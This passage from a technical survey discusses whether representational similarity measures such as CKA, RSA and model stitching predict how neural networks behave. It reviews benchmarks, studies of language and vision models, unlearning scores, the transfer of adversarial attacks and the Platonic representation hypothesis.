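Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. "Invariance" here means a change to the input that a network ignores, not a change to the activations that a measure ignores. The procedure has three steps:

1. For each training image $x$, start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations are almost the same as for $x$. Call the result $x'$.
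2. Train the map on these new images, using the receiver's outputs or activations for $x'$ as the target.
3. Test the stitched network on ordinary images.

The sender represents $x'$ and $x$ in the same way. If the receiver does too, the training targets are the same as for ordinary images, and the map should still work. If the receiver depends on something that does not affect the sender, the targets change and the map learns the wrong relation. Training on the original labels would not reveal this difference between the networks, because the labels do not depend on how the receiver responds to $x'$.

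They measured similarity by comparing the full output probabilities. For one input with output distributions $P$ and $P'$, the score is

$$\frac{P\cdot P'}{\max(P\cdot P,\;P'\cdot P')},$$

averaged over the test images. One sender had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by coloured pixels that indicated the class, while the receiver had learned from normal images. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers with every training target. With the new procedure, agreement fell to chance when the target came from the receiver.

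Direct matching did not fully solve the problem either. Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a network trained on ten ImageNet classes into a CIFAR-10 classifier. They used images with class-specific pixels that were absent from both networks' training data. Ordinary stitching used those pixels under every training target, including direct matching. The new procedure greatly reduced this effect.

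They also compared stitching with CKA on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained the map to match the receiver's activations at the stitched layer and at later layers, and calculated CKA both on ordinary test images and on images altered to produce the same activations in the sender. With the altered images, they found differences that ordinary CKA and ordinary stitching had both missed. CKA on the altered images could still differ considerably from the stricter stitching score, so it was not a substitute for testing the readout.

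A low score on the stricter test is harder to interpret than a high one. The altered images start as noise and may not resemble the networks' usual inputs, so two networks could fail the test and still agree on natural images. Training can also fail to find a good map. When Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a large vision Transformer to itself on ImageNet-100, using its own outputs as the target, training did not find the obvious solution, which was to leave the activations unchanged.

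## How well similarity scores track behaviour in trained models

Proofs and constructed examples show that networks can be similar in geometry without being similar in behaviour, and vice versa, but not how often this happens in trained networks. To find out, researchers collect many trained networks and check whether those with similar representations also behave alike. The relation ranges from strong to almost nonexistent, depending on the networks, the inputs and the behaviour measured.

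### A benchmark based on rank correlation

Ding and colleagues, who deleted components from BERT, also designed a more general test with four steps:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as their layer or random seed.
2. Take the one with the highest accuracy as the reference, $A$.
3. For every other representation $B$, compute its distance from the reference, $d(A,B)$, and the difference in accuracy, $|f(A)-f(B)|$.
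4. Calculate the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

The choice of reference matters because two weak networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, so their representations may be far apart. The accuracy $f$ can come from a probe on the representation or from the whole network. The table gives the Spearman correlations for BERT language models in the first six rows and ResNet image classifiers in the last three.

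| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | probe, question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
| Pretraining seed, layer | probe, film reviews | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Pretraining seed, deleted components | probe, film reviews | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning seed | HANS | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | antonym stress test | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
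| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | numerical stress test | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |
| Training seed, layer | probe, CIFAR-100 | 0.485 | 0.507 | – |
| Training seed, layer | probe, house numbers | 0.363 | 0.372 | – |
| Training seed | corrupted images | 0.060 | 0.041 | – |

The image layers had more units than there were test images, so PWCCA has no values there.

The highest correlations come from large manipulations. Moving to another layer changes both the representation and the probe's accuracy, so a measure that only counted the layers between two representations might also correlate well with behaviour. A measure that only counted deleted components might too.

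The more informative HANS result comes from 100 networks that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the seed for fine-tuning on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first. HANS contains misleading pairs, such as "the judge thanked the baker" and "the baker thanked the judge", where the words match but the second sentence doesn't follow. The networks performed similarly on ordinary pairs, but their accuracy on these misleading pairs ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Ding and colleagues computed the distances between the networks' representations on ordinary MNLI sentences, and these distances gave some indication of how the networks would behave on unusual inputs.

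The stress tests used 100 smaller BERT models, made by combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The correlations nearly disappeared in these tests. Ding and colleagues suggest this may be because accuracy varied less than on HANS, or because it is harder to account for both kinds of seed at once.

A simple model shows how both explanations could work. Suppose the distance between two networks is the sum of a part that reflects their difference in behaviour, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ across the comparisons, and an unrelated part with standard deviation $\sigma_u$. If the two parts are independent, the correlation between distance and behaviour is

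$$r = \frac{\sigma_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_u^2}}.$$

When $\sigma_b$ is three times $\sigma_u$, $r$ is 0.95. When it is a third of $\sigma_u$, $r$ is 0.32. A wide spread of behaviour makes $\sigma_b$ larger, and starting all the networks from the same pretrained model probably makes $\sigma_u$ smaller. The same measure can therefore appear to track behaviour well in one collection of networks and poorly in another.

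### Comparing predictions across vision models

Two models can be equally accurate yet give different answers, so later studies compared predictions more closely. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 datasets. Some datasets kept the ImageNet labels but altered the pictures, for example by reducing objects to silhouettes. Others introduced new tasks, such as recognising flowers.

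For each model and dataset, they trained a linear readout, usually on the layer before the output. They compared the readouts' predictions on new images in several ways, including the correlation of their probabilities, the kinds of mistakes they made and their error consistency. They then correlated the resulting table of behavioural similarity between models with the corresponding table for each representational measure.

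| Measure | Mean correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Mean CCA | 0.22 |

The behavioural measures correlated more strongly with one another (mean 0.85) than the representational measures did (mean 0.58), so the choice of representational measure mattered more than the choice of behavioural measure.

However, the collection included untrained versions of AlexNet, ResNet and two Transformers. Procrustes separated trained from untrained networks very well, with average similarity 3.73 standard deviations higher within the two groups than between them. The difference was only 0.55 for linear predictivity and 0.57 for CCA. Bo and colleagues point out that linear regression can often predict an untrained network's activations from a trained network's, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the two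 networks are alike.

A representational similarity measure can correlate strongly with behavioural similarity because it separates trained from untrained networks, even if it doesn't help distinguish between trained ones. If four of the 19 models are untrained, there are 105 trained pairs and 60 mixed pairs. Suppose the trained pairs average 0.8 on both representational and behavioural similarity, the mixed pairs average 0.3 on both, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.1. The correlation across these 165 pairs is then about 0.85, even if the two similarities are unrelated within each group. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly tested coarse distinctions like that between trained and untrained networks.

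Their results also concern newly trained linear readouts. CKA should in theory do well with these, because Harvey and colleagues showed that it equals the normalised average agreement between optimal linear readouts over random tasks. The networks' own later layers could use the same activations differently. Bo and colleagues also note that other measures might do better with other readouts, such as sparse ones that use only a few units.

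### Networks that differ only in their random seed

A stricter test compares networks that share an architecture and training data. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) benchmarks 24 similarity measures on image, language and graph networks (the last process linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with the networks' predictions. For each architecture and dataset, these two tests compare the last hidden layers of ten networks trained with different seeds.

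The table gives Spearman correlations for one network type in each field: GraphSAGE for graphs, BERT for language and ResNet18 for images. Positive values mean that networks with more similar representations also had more similar accuracies or outputs. The output columns compare two networks' full lists of label probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Jaccard similarity is the number of an input's nearest neighbours that appear in both networks, divided by the number that appear in either.

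| Measure | Accuracy, graphs | Accuracy, language | Accuracy, images | Outputs, graphs | Outputs, language | Outputs, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 | −0.33 | −0.02 | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |
| Jaccard | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

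Most of these measures tracked output probabilities better than accuracy, especially for BERT. But the best correlations were only moderate, and those for image classifiers were low. The smaller correlations are also uncertain, because ten networks give only 45 pairs and each network appears in nine of them.

The ranking of measures changes from one test to another. PWCCA ranked first on HANS, but in this benchmark, the pairs of BERT models it rated as more similar tended to have outputs that differed more. Over all six tests, linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Klabunde and colleagues conclude that no measure is best everywhere.

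### Telling groups of models apart

In the other four tests, the experimenters create the differences between networks. In one, they train groups of networks on data where an added feature, or shortcut, reveals the correct label in a different share of examples for each group. A measure does well if it gives higher similarity to pairs of networks from the same group than to pairs from different groups. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and roughly equals the share of same-group pairs at chance level.

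Linear CKA scored 1.00 on this test for the graph and image networks but only 0.38 for BERT. Its correlation with output differences was lowest for the image networks, so detecting the shortcuts almost perfectly didn't mean it could track smaller differences between seeds. Klabunde and colleagues caution that experimenters can't fully control what a network learns.

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested how well four measures separated 35 vision models into families, defined by architecture and by whether training used labels. A randomly chosen pair from the same family scored higher than a pair from different families 91.2% of the time for RSA, 90.9% for soft matching, 89.9% for Procrustes and 81.1% for linear predictivity. In the later comparison of seven measures, Wu and colleagues combined the scores into a single network of similarities between models. The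 gap between same-family and different-family pairs was 12.42 standard deviations for this network, compared with 3.95 for RSA, the best single measure.

But a measure that separates model families better doesn't necessarily track behaviour better. In Bo and colleagues' study, soft matching distinguished architectures best, with a gap of 1.61 standard deviations. The best behavioural measure reached only 0.61, because convolutional networks and Transformers behaved much alike. A measure that emphasises architecture can therefore reflect differences that have little effect on predictions.

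Training may affect representational similarity more than architecture does. In the combined analysis by Wu and colleagues, the representations of ResNets trained without labels were more similar to those of Transformers trained without labels than to those of ordinary ResNets. The study compared only representations, so it doesn't show whether the models' predictions would form the same groups.

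### Inputs that require fine distinctions

Whether similarity tracks performance also depends on the images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The study computed the linear CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then correlated these values between datasets. The average correlation was 0.756, so pairs that were relatively similar on one dataset usually remained so on another.

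The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or model size. Similarities between self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over best, and their similarities to other kinds of models also carried over well. Similarities between ordinary classifiers and models trained on images with captions carried over worst.

Ciernik and colleagues also compared CKA with the difference in accuracy between models. The correlation was weak on ImageNet, which covers many kinds of object, and many pairs of models were both accurate despite having dissimilar representations. The correlation was strong on datasets confined to one kind of object, such as flowers, where models with similar representations usually had similar accuracies. It was consistently low on specialised datasets, such as medical images.

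They suggest that models can classify varied images in several ways, including by using background cues, while telling closely related categories apart requires more specific features. This fits the finding that some differences between models show up on images of dogs alone but not on a mixture of categories. A wider spread of accuracies on some datasets could also contribute. Since the comparison used only accuracy, the weak result on ImageNet doesn't rule out a stronger relation between CKA and agreement on individual images.

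Language models' representations also match more closely on coarse distinctions than on fine ones. Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, compared 16 models using a form of RSA that can give more weight to sentence pairs that lie close together. Ordinary RSA on web text averaged about 0.53. The score fell to about 0.31 when they counted only pairs in which one sentence was among the other's nearest 20% in at least one model, and to about 0.10 when they narrowed this to the nearest 0.5%.

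Some of this fall may occur because distances between close neighbours cover a narrower range, so small errors matter more. But Wu and Khosla show with artificial data that the score can rise for close neighbours if models share local structure and arrange the broader groups differently. They didn't compare the models' outputs, but an ordinary RSA score mostly reflects how models separate broad topics, so it may be a poor guide to tasks that depend on small differences in wording.

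### Language models and their answers

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether language models have more similar hidden states when they give the same answer. They used 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. For each pair of models, they computed linear CKA separately for groups of problems, using middle-layer activations at the last token of the question, before either model produced an answer.

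| Problems included | Mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Same answer | 0.906 |
| Different answers | 0.951 |
| Both correct | 0.897 |
| Both wrong | 0.959 |
| One correct, one wrong | 0.935 |

The models' representations were thus more similar on problems where the models disagreed. But the groups of problems differed in size and content. Usama and Chang used the ordinary CKA formula, whose upward bias is larger for smaller groups, so differences in group size could account for some or all of the gap between 0.906 and 0.951. The mix of subjects may matter too, because questions from different subjects differ in large ways that all the models can represent.

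A second comparison is less vulnerable to this bias because its groups were of similar size. Mean CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. The overlap of nearest neighbours was also lower on the easier problems, at 0.584 compared with 0.645. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has fewer correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they acknowledge that they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

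These comparisons measure how similar a pair of models' representations are on different problems, whereas the benchmarks for vision models and BERT compare different pairs of models on the same inputs. Both patterns can hold at once, because two models might be most alike on problems that confuse them both, while pairs with higher CKA across all the problems still agree more often.

Usama and Chang also found that, across all 800 problems, CKA was higher between untrained models (0.864) than between trained ones (0.612). Sharing an architecture can therefore produce a high score before the models have learned anything. A CKA of 0.8 between two language models isn't evidence of shared learning unless it exceeds the CKA between untrained versions of the same models.

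*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025), a smaller study, found a positive relation within single models. It tested whether a model answers the same questions alike in different languages. It also measured how similar the hidden states within Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B were for sentences and their translations, after subtracting the similarity of unrelated sentences. Pairs of languages with more consistent answers also had more similar hidden states. Both languages in a pair pass through the same later layers, so the readouts can't differ as they can between two separate models. The study examined only some layers, and its measure of agreement works only for multiple-choice questions.

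### Similarity and cooperation

Behaviour can also mean what two models achieve together. Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, had 23 language models play games in all 276 possible pairs, including each model with itself. For each pair, they averaged linear CKA over every combination of layers from the two models. Because every model appears in many pairs, their regression allowed for each model's general tendency to do well or badly.

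In one game, a model chose a secret word and gave a one-word hint, and its partner had to guess the word. The predicted number of correct guesses was 66.2% higher for the most similar pair than for the least similar pair. More similar pairs also did better in three games about money or numbers, but they produced fewer distinct results in creative tasks, such as writing a haiku after sharing ideas.

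Models with similar representations might cooperate better only because they make the same choices. Potter and colleagues tested this by adding the difference between the models' choices to the regression. Representational similarity still predicted success in two of the games, one about contributing to a shared fund and one about dividing a dollar. In the third, where players try to guess two-thirds of the average number chosen, the difference in choices predicted the score and representational similarity no longer did.

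The result is good evidence that CKA carries information about how models interact, but cooperating successfully isn't the same as giving the same answers. The cause is also uncertain. Similarity remained the strongest predictor after Potter and colleagues accounted for model family, tokenizer, size and whether the two models were identical, but they suggest that it may partly reflect hidden factors such as overlapping training data.

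### Early and late layers

One theoretical reason to compare late layers is that the results deriving matching representations from matching output probabilities apply only to the last layer. Much of the geometry of early layers also comes from the inputs. Most of the vision studies used layers near the output but didn't test whether similarity scores from earlier layers would have tracked behaviour less well.

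The evidence from language models is mixed. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Mean CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so high similarity in earlier layers doesn't guarantee high similarity in later ones. But another comparison in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop seems to depend on how one selects and groups the layers.

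Potter and colleagues found that the first third of the layers best predicted both cooperation and novelty. They suggest that a shared basic understanding of words matters more for these games than similar later processing. The most useful layer may therefore depend on the behaviour, and researchers would have to test several layers to find it.

### From many models to a single pair

A correlation across many networks gives only limited information about any two of them. Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's $\tau$. If we choose two networks at random and there are no ties, the one with the representation closer to the reference is also closer to it in accuracy with probability $(1+\tau)/2$. For linear CKA on HANS, $\tau$ is 0.329, so this probability is about 66%. On the numerical stress test it is 54%, just above the 50% expected by chance. Even for film-review probes on different layers,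 where the Spearman correlation was 0.905, it is 87%.

A rank correlation also doesn't provide a threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same whether every CKA in the study was between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.95 and 0.99. A researcher who finds a CKA of 0.95 between two new models can't use the correlation alone to estimate how often they will agree.

High similarity scores may also track behaviour more closely than low ones. In the stitching experiments by Almudévar and Ortega, nearly all pairs of layers with very high representational similarity were functionally similar, but so were many pairs with low similarity. A high score was therefore much more informative than a low one, and a single correlation across the whole range obscures that difference.

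## Which uses of the measures depend on behaviour

A similarity score can support some conclusions without any test of behaviour, for example that one network's third layer corresponds to another's fourth, that ten consecutive layers arrange the inputs in nearly the same way, or that a layer stopped changing halfway through training. These conclusions require enough inputs and a suitable choice of invariances, but no assumption about readouts.

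The claim that two models will act alike always depends on behaviour. A company that wants to replace a model with a compressed copy should compare the two models' outputs, which requires no access to the activations. The test should include unusual inputs that the copy will meet in use. A high CKA score can't replace this test, but if the outputs differ, comparing the models' representations layer by layer may help locate the cause.

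Most published applications fall between these two cases, and their conclusions often go further than the geometry alone allows.

### Human judgements and brains

Researchers often rank vision models by how well their activations predict human choices or brain recordings, and treat the best predictor as the best model of human vision. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Itamar Avitan and Tal Golan tested whether this procedure identifies the right model when the answer is known.

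The human data were 4.5 million judgements from a task in which people saw three photographs of objects and chose the odd one out. If $S_{ij}$ is the inner product between a model's activations for pictures $i$ and $j$, the model predicts that people choose picture $a$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(S_{bc}/T)}{\exp(S_{ab}/T) + \exp(S_{ac}/T) + \exp(S_{bc}/T)},$$

where $T$ sets how random the choices are. Picture $a$ is the likely choice when $b$ and $c$ are the most similar pair. This formula is an explicit readout, so here the geometry does determine the predicted behaviour.

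To improve the predictions, researchers usually multiply the activations by a fitted matrix $W$, which gives $S = XWW^\top X^\top$. But $W$ can stretch and shear the activation space, so it also changes the geometry that they want to evaluate. Avitan and Golan measured the effect in four steps:

1. They fitted a separate $W$ for each of 20 vision models to the human judgements, and set $T$ so that simulated answers varied as much as people's.
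2. They picked one model as the true one and used it to generate synthetic answers.
3. They fitted all 20 models to those answers from scratch and tested their predictions on new pictures.
4. They counted a success if the true model predicted best.

They ran 600 simulations for each amount of data. With a few thousand judgements, the procedure identified the true model less than 20% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy was still below 50% with 100,000 judgements and below 80% with 4.2 million. Reducing every model to 500 principal components, so that each $W$ had the same size, did not help.

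The errors were systematic. One model, a version of CLIP, was often selected when another model had generated the answers. Models whose geometry had to change a lot to fit the human judgements were harder to identify. Restricting $W$ made the models easier to tell apart but worse at predicting people's choices.

Inferring geometry from behaviour fails in these experiments because several models, once adjusted by $W$, can predict the same choices. Collecting more judgements of the same kind helps only to a limited extent. Avitan and Golan recommend using pictures for which the models make conflicting predictions.

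The simulations covered only this task, so they don't show how often comparisons with brain recordings pick the wrong model. Confounded test images are also a problem for those comparisons. To claim that a network recognises objects as people do, researchers therefore also need to compare the network's errors with people's, using pictures that separate the features each might be using.

### What fine-tuning changed

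*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a language model a new task. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on fixed example answers, while reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that the model produces itself. At similar accuracy on the new task, the supervised models lost more of their earlier abilities.

The researchers measured those abilities directly, with six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming. They also compared each trained model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's, because a model can fail a benchmark just by answering in the wrong format. They used a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

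These scores agree with the benchmarks but could not have replaced them, because rotating the activations does not change the measure, even when the later layers have not adapted to the rotation.

A fine-tuned network keeps the original's units, so one can also compare their activations unit by unit. Shenfeld and colleagues did this with a small network that they trained to classify digits and clothing, then fine-tuned on digits alone. The size of the activation change explained only about half of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing ($R^2$ of 0.52 or 0.55, depending on the distance). The KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned outputs on the digits explained nearly all of it ($R^2 = 0.96$). In the language models, the KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71.

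This experiment did not test CKA as a predictor, but it gives a good reason to compare outputs first. Showing that a model has kept a particular ability still requires testing that ability.

### Whether a model has unlearned something

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of some training data without retraining from scratch. The ideal result is a network that resembles one trained without those data. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *POUR*, noted that some methods change only the final classifier, so that a linear probe can still recover the supposedly forgotten information from the activations. They therefore proposed a score based on CKA with the retrained network:

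$$\text{score} = \frac{2\,c_f\,c_r}{c_f + c_r},$$

where $c_f$ is the CKA on images of the forgotten class and $c_r$ is the CKA on the remaining images.

They also measured accuracy and how well an attack could use the activations to guess whether an image was in the training set. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-100. POUR-P removes one direction from the network's final features, and POUR-D trains the network to reproduce the result.

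| Network | Accuracy, forgotten class | Accuracy, other classes | CKA-based score | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with nothing removed | 92% | 77.7% | 0.68 | 62% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 76.3% | 1.00 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 6% | 50.5% | 0.44 | 50% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 77.7% | – | 62% |
| POUR-D | 1% | 73.4% | 0.65 | 46% |

The original network scored at least as high as every unlearning method in the study, although it still recognised 92% of the images that were meant to be forgotten. Its score was high because the retrained network, which was trained without the class, arranged those images fairly similarly to the original ($c_f = 0.60$).

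Another weakness of the formula is that it leaves out the distances between forgotten and remaining images, which determine whether a classifier can separate the forgotten class from the rest. One CKA compares the forgotten images only with one another, and the other does the same for the remaining images.

When no retrained network is available, Le and colleagues replace $c_f$ with one minus the CKA between the unlearned and original networks. The resulting score rises with any large change in the representation, so adding a strong unit that the readout ignores could raise it without removing any information.

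The accuracy and attack results are thus better evidence of unlearning than the CKA-based score, but they measure different things. POUR-P reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero without making the attack any less successful. One can test whether the network can still distinguish the class by training a new probe on its activations and comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on the retrained network. The retrained network is the right baseline because features learned from other classes may be enough to recognise the missing one.

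### Whether an attack will transfer

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input that causes a model to give a wrong answer. An attacker without access to the target model can design the change on a substitute and hope it also works on the target. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose using CKA to choose substitutes for security tests. They recommend at least one with high similarity to the target and one with low similarity, and suggest 0.55 and 0.35 as possible thresholds. They ran no experiments of their own, but cite earlier work in which CKA helped estimate how often attacks succeed.

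For this to work, models that arrange ordinary images alike must also be vulnerable to the same small changes. If $\ell_B$ is the target's loss, a small change $\delta$ to the input raises that loss by about $\delta^\top\nabla\ell_B$. An attack designed on substitute A mostly follows A's gradient, $\nabla\ell_A$, so its success against the target depends on the angle between the two gradients. CKA on unaltered images measures neither gradient. In the earlier example, one network responded to roundness and the other to gloss, and their CKA was 1 on the balloon, light bulb, dog and sheep. But making the balloon less round without making it less glossy would fool only the roundness network.

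An organisation testing its own model can run the attacks on it directly. CKA then only helps to choose the substitutes, and the measured success rates are valid even if the substitutes are poorly chosen. But if the attacks rarely succeed, the organisation can't conclude that the model is safe from attacks built with substitutes it didn't try. Cox and Bunzel want to estimate the risk from those attacks by regression, which would require evidence that CKA predicts whether attacks transfer to that kind of model.

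### Training one network towards another's geometry

CKA can also be part of a training loss. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, trained a target network to do a task while matching the layers of a fixed guide network:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \sum_i \big(1 - \mathrm{CKA}(X_i, G_i)\big),$$

where $X_i$ and $G_i$ are the activations of corresponding layers in the target and the guide.

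Deep fully connected image classifiers no longer began overfitting immediately when guided by a ResNet. Recurrent networks copied sequences better with a Transformer as guide, and Transformers computed parity better with a recurrent guide. The researchers measured task performance directly, so they didn't have to infer these improvements from CKA.

Many of the gains remained when the guide was untrained. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that matching the geometry can transfer useful properties of an architecture without transferring learned knowledge. The result supports their interpretation because an untrained guide has no useful answers to copy.

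The target can become more accurate without coming to behave like its guide. If the guide is a trained network, one can test whether the target behaves like it by comparing the two networks' answers item by item, including on inputs unlike the training data.

### Whether large models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that the distances between data points become more similar across vision and language models as the models get larger. It proposes that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The trend concerns geometry, so testing it requires no behavioural data. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the prediction to brain recordings, which larger models and those trained on several kinds of data should match more closely.

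Other proposed consequences do depend on behaviour. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shared representations could make models interoperable and help researchers transfer and interpret what models have learned. Those benefits require the models to use their representations in compatible ways.

Several replies dispute the geometric claim itself. The original study mainly measured the fraction of an item's ten nearest neighbours that two models share, using 1,024 pairs of images and captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, searched for neighbours in much larger collections. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still had overlaps between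 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. A large collection offers closer matches, so the vision model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. The models therefore agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. More detailed captions narrowed the gap only until they reached 100 to 250 words.

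Gröger and colleagues found that calibration greatly weakened the trend in CKA, and concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on local distances. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours among 1,024 items is about 1% of the items, so this "local" agreement is also coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour measures and CKA differ in what they compare as well as in scale. The contrast between them therefore can't by itself establish that convergence is local.

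The choice of measure also affects how large the remaining gap looks. On ImageNet pictures with long captions, CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its level between vision models, while RSA reached only 51–58%. Three components made up 80% of the weight in CKA, so it mostly measured the coarse distinctions that both kinds of model share.

The link with capability is also uncertain. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that similarity correlates with performance only under the neighbour measure. Koepke and colleagues found that even this trend levelled off for recent language models when they measured capability with reasoning benchmarks. They compared each language model with a fixed set of vision models, so improving the language and vision models together might give a different result.

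None of this shows whether models use the representations they share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to analyse representations by the tasks they serve. Usama and Chang tried to test this causally in language models. They trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe relied on changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more problems.

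Usama and Chang infer that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. The evidence for sharing is weak, because the probe beat the simple guess by only three percentage points. The probe may also have detected how hard a question was, which a model doesn't need to use to answer it. A more informative intervention would change a feature that the answer requires, such as a number in an arithmetic problem. Usama and Chang are still right to warn against treating convergence as evidence of truth, because models can converge on the same mistakes.

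*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tests the effect on outputs more directly. For each word, it finds the direction in a language model's hidden layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, and does the same for the classes of an image classifier. A single rotation fitted on some of the words approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words and classes not used in the fitting. Rotating a word's direction into the text input of an image generator changes the object in the picture, so the correspondence has a causal effect on the output.

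Similarity between two models' word directions is evidence about their readouts, which CKA leaves out. But the models give the same outputs only if the same rotation aligns both their activations and their word directions. Suppose a layer has two units, and the second model has the same activations as the first but has all its word directions turned by 90 degrees. The activations match without any rotation, while the word directions match only after one, so the two models favour different words.
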